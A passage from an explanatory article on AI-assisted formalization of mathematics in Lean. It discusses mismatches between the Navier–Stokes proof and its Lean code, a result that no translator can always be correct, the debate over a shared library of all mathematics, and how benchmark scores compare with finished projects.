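The `have` line gives the right factorization, and the last line uses the fact that both factors are at least zero. Lean accepts the proof, but this doesn't confirm the written argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found two such mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. One is in a lemma about solving Nφ = F, where F is a smooth function on a two-dimensional torus and N is a kind of derivative. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution φ using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem uses m + 5, so it proves a weaker bound than the paper states.

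The difference comes from how the two proofs add up an infinite series. Both break F into waves, labeled by pairs of whole numbers k, and need the contributions of the waves to have a finite sum. Using m + 4 derivatives of F makes the contribution of wave k shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Solving the equation costs one power of 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives of φ costs another m. That leaves

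(m + 4) − 1 − m = 3.

In two dimensions the sum is finite whenever this exponent is above 2, so the paper's version works. The Lean proof uses an exponent of 4, which also works but requires one more derivative. The mismatch doesn't indicate an error in the paper. It also doesn't weaken the final theorem, because F is smooth and has as many derivatives as the proof needs.

The other mismatch is in a proof that two solutions must be the same. The paper and the Lean code bound the same quantity, but they use different inequalities and get different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues checked both examples by hand after GPT-6 Astra had also identified the differences. They make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

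A formalization of a paper's main theorem is enough for someone who wants to know whether the theorem is true, but not for someone who plans to reuse a lemma from the paper. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalizations of "the results presented in" the papers, which could mean only the main theorems. Avigad and colleagues have little doubt about the Navier–Stokes theorem, although they find most of the written proof incomprehensible. They report that in a larger collection of results that OpenAI released in October, many of the written and Lean versions differ, some significantly.

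### Why no translator can always be right

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that a perfect translator is impossible. Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial equation in n and some other unknowns, and defines m as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The textbook then sets r = 1/(m + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The remark is trivial if r exists, but r might not exist. The equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n and y = 0, so neither m nor r exists for it. In that case, a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark.

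Lean would not detect the problem. Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. In Lean, m would therefore be 0, r would be 1, and the identity would hold.

A program that always translates or refuses correctly would have to work out whether m exists for any equation of this kind. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can do this when the equations may have nine or more unknowns besides n. No program can always tell whether other programs eventually stop, and even one that could would fail at this task. More complicated definitions make the problem harder, with no limit on how hard it can get.

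This theorem rules out a translator that gives a correct verdict on every possible text. It doesn't limit how many ordinary textbook statements a model can translate, because authors rarely define a number without knowing that it exists. A translator could also leave the existence of m as a separate claim for someone to prove. So the theorem doesn't explain the low scores on MathAtlas. The default value of 0 is a more practical concern, since a similar convention made the Lean version of the claim about inverse matrices false.

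### Whether to formalize everything now

Asher supports Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which would put all known mathematics into one public Lean library. Lichtman estimates that this would take about 10 billion lines, roughly 770 times as many as the Fermat proof.

Asher's main argument for a shared library is that without one, each new result requires formalizing the same foundations again. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. The disproof is short but uses class field theory, an area of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A formalization that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while the complete version took 1.2 million.

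Avigad and colleagues doubt that quickly written code will be reusable. In February 2026, Math Inc. used AI to formalize Maryna Viazovska's results on sphere packing, which another team was already working on. That team tried to clean up the AI-generated code for the eight-dimensional case, then decided it was easier to throw it away and start again, still with help from AI. Buzzard is continuing his own Fermat project, which follows a more modern proof.

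Nobody seriously doubted the theorems in these cases. Avigad and colleagues argue that such a formalization is valuable for what people can do with it afterward, such as finding generalizations or connections between fields. They fear that a huge library nobody uses would waste money, discourage better work and make a second attempt harder to organize. They don't object to AI itself, and they praise OpenAI's work on the Erdős conjecture and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function because other mathematicians have built on both.

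Asher agrees with some of this. He points out that the Fermat code would be hard to build on, and he wants each concept in the shared library to have a single definition. He also describes practical obstacles, such as build time. The Fermat proof takes about five and a half hours to build on a 96-core machine, and if the time grew in proportion to the code, 10 billion lines would take almost six months.

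They disagree mainly about urgency, and about whether it takes less work to repair poor code later or to write it well from the start. So far the evidence suggests writing it well from the start. The sphere-packing team discarded its AI-written code, and an expert approved only one of the 62 definitions that an agent wrote for Ilin and Nugent. But better models could make repairs easier. Tau Ceti, a library written by AI, is an attempt at a compromise. People control the plans that direct the work, and each contribution is reviewed.

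### Finished projects and benchmarks

A finished project can show that a formalization is possible even when models score low on a benchmark. It can also test definitions in a way that MathAtlas does not. The definitions in the Fermat proof, for example, had to support thousands of later theorems.

But people choose their projects, often for good reasons that also make success more likely. Gloeckle and colleagues picked a book that suited Mathlib, Anthropic picked a theorem whose proof mathematicians had studied and simplified for three decades, and Armstrong worked in his own field. A list of seven finished papers also doesn't show how many the author attempted. Anthropic reported its failed attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody knows how many other projects people have abandoned without reporting them.

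Human guidance is also hard to measure. On some of Meta's books, people sent a few messages of general advice a day, and on others they sent none. Armstrong chooses the sources and models and decides how many agents to use. A benchmark gives every system the same tasks under the same conditions, so differences in guidance don't affect the comparison.

A benchmark also has a known number of items, so its success rate can be calculated. Patel and colleagues scored about 43,000 items without removing those that were too hard. ATLAS also has a known number of targets, so its results show that the agents completed only 40% of those on Lie groups.

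The 71.3% for ATLAS and the 9.8% for MathAtlas come from different books and graders, and from very different amounts of work. To compare them fairly, researchers could give agents a random sample of MathAtlas theorems, along with the textbooks and a fixed budget, and have experts grade every result. At Meta's $300 per target, 100 theorems would cost about $30,000, though the total would probably be higher because theorems from different books would share fewer definitions.
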